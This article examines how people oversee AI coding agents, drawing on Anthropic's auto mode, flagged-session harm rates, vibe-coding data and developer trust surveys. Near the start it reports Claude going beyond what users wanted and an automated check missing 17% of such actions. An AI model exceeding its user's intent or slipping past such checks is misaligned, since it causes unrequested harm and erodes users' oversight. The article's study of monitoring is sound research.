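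Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces most prompts, relies on errors being recoverable. It lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because users can review those edits through version control. Riskier actions, such as most shell commands, go through an automated check. This is close to what Glassman and colleagues propose, but it protects users only if they review the edits.

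In an early test, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic concedes that someone who carefully approves every action by hand might be worse off with auto mode.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done in auto mode with the harm done when users approved actions themselves. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and a model graded the harm in each from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

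Harm rated 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These rates cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, so they are not the rates for ordinary sessions. Across all sessions, the result would reverse if the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as sessions with manual approval. For example, if there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode, serious harm would have occurred in 63 sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode. Nothing suggests that the systems did flag auto mode sessions that much more often, but Anthropic does not give the numbers needed to rule it out.

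People also chose which mode to use, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. A fairer comparison would assign the mode at random and have graders assess a random sample of sessions without knowing the mode. Still, the figures show that serious, unrequested harm sometimes gets past a person approving actions by hand.

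### Correcting afterwards or no longer looking

These records may show that users have sensibly moved from approving each step to correcting the result. If people stop only about one dangerous command in seven when asked to approve it, they lose little by turning the prompts off, and they can use the time they save to check the finished work. Or the records may show that users have stopped paying attention, in which case someone who clicks through prompts because nothing has gone wrong lately may check the results just as carelessly.

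In Baumann and colleagues' logs, programmers often objected to the agents' work. Only 59.4% of the code the agents wrote ended up in a commit, and most of the rest was code that users decided not to keep. The objections and the discarded code suggest that users were still checking the agents' work.

However, vibe coding, which Baumann and colleagues define as the agent writing more than 99% of the committed code, rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when they and the agent wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could mean either that the agent's work was better or that users examined it less.

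An automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many new vulnerabilities per committed line in vibe-coded work as in code that people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as in jointly written code. This suggests that users examined vibe-coded work less, since we would expect fewer flaws if they had kept more lines because the code was better. However, the projects may have differed in other ways, and code can do exactly what the user asked and still be insecure.

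Someone who checks a program by running it can also easily miss security flaws, because the program appears to work. The most likely explanation is therefore that people check both whether the agent is doing the right thing and whether the result seems to work, and miss errors that neither check reveals.

Users' skill matters too. In its June report, Anthropic looked at sessions that ran into trouble, such as a failed test. Experts still succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of their troubled sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of theirs, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. But Claude rated people's expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether they corrected it and what they asked it to verify, so some of the link between expertise and recovery may come from this method.

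Researchers would need to know which turns contained mistakes to tell whether people are still monitoring the agent. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of turns and the user interrupts 9% of turns. If she is watching carefully, she might interrupt 60% of the turns with mistakes and about 3% of the others. If she interrupts only when she gets impatient, she might interrupt 9% of both. Anthropic reports only the overall rate, which is the same in both cases.

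Researchers could plant mistakes, or have experts identify existing ones, and count those that users accepted but then found and reversed within a month. Doing this for the same people before and after they turned off approval prompts would separate the two explanations. Catching at least as many errors afterwards would mean they were checking at a better point in their work, while catching far fewer would mean they had stopped checking. Records of whether people opened the changed files or ran tests before committing would be easier to collect, but someone can open a file without reading it.

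### What people say about trust and checking

The largest recent survey is the *Developer Survey 2026* from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered a question about how much they trust AI output at work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
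| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The most popular answer fits the claim about recoverable errors well, because it makes trust depend on being able to check the output, not on knowing how reliable the system is. But the survey may make people's trust look more fine-grained than it is, because most of the answer options name a condition or a kind of task. Someone with one overall impression of AI had no obvious option to choose.

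Stack Overflow describes the results as a huge increase in trust, from 31% of respondents in 2025 to 87% in 2026, but the two figures are not comparable because the answer options changed. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. Someone who distrusted AI in 2025 could truthfully say in 2026 that she trusts it when she can easily verify the output. The respondents also do not represent all developers because, as Our World in Data points out, frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey.

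Respondents seem to prefer AI for work they can judge. When they develop with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know, while 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*. Mistakes are easier to recognise in familiar code and usually easier to reverse before release. Employers' rules about live systems may explain some of the difference.

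The survey provides less evidence about whether people check AI answers. 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources, but only 16% said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check the source of an AI answer, a smaller share than the year before. People may be checking elsewhere, such as in official documentation, or they may value citations without opening them.

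A survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, also suggests that checking takes a lot of time. 58% said they needed more time to review AI output, and 42% said they needed more time to correct or rewrite it, as IT之家 reported in *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). The share of developers willing to leave code review entirely to AI rose from 33% to 43% in a year, according to JetBrains figures in ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」* (2026).

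Lee and colleagues (2025) asked more directly how trust affects checking. They surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI. According to the summary in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), people reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more when they were confident that they could do it themselves or evaluate the AI's output. General trust in AI made no significant difference.

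If this reflects what people do, trust still matters when errors are easy to undo, because it affects how closely people check the AI's work. Checking less closely is sensible when the AI is good at the task but dangerous otherwise. The effect came from people's confidence in the AI on the particular task, not their overall attitude to AI, so a survey of general trust alone may miss it.

Lee and colleagues also found that people's thinking shifted from producing work to verifying facts, fitting the AI's answers into their own work and overseeing the task, as *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes. But people rated their own thinking, and nobody tested whether those who reported more of it caught more errors. The survey also cannot show whether confidence in the AI or checking its work came first. Someone who has checked closely and found few mistakes may become more confident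 in the AI and then check less.

### Why self-reports and records may disagree

In the survey, 48% of developers said they trust AI when they can verify its output, and usage records show that users approve 97% of prompts. These figures can be consistent, because a programmer may approve every command without reading it and then carefully test the finished program. Her survey answer would be truthful even though her approvals looked careless.

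For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who work in software and surveyed another 115 about how they supervise agents. Some set limits in advance, some watched the agent work, and some reviewed the result. How closely they looked depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was and how much time they had. A log of approval prompts would not show the limits people had set beforehand or any review they did outside the tool. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

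A survey counts each person once, while a log of prompts gives the most weight to the people who see the most prompts. When a survey asks about trust in general, people may describe the rule they usually follow, or the one they think they should follow, and forget the times they were busy and ignored it.

People can also be wrong about their own work. Becker and colleagues, cited by Salerno and colleagues, found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down on projects they knew well, although the developers thought they had worked faster. Salerno and colleagues also cite eye-tracking research in which programmers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. The programmers also behaved differently from how they had said they would.

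Records from shared projects also seem to conflict with the JetBrains survey. Gao and colleagues, also cited by Salerno and colleagues, found that pull requests (proposals to add code to a project) written partly by AI got fewer recorded comments and reviews than those written by people alone, and that projects accepted them faster. Most developers in the survey said they needed more time for review. Both could be true if AI produces much more code. If a team handles twice as many pull requests and spends a quarter less time on each, its total review time still rises by half.
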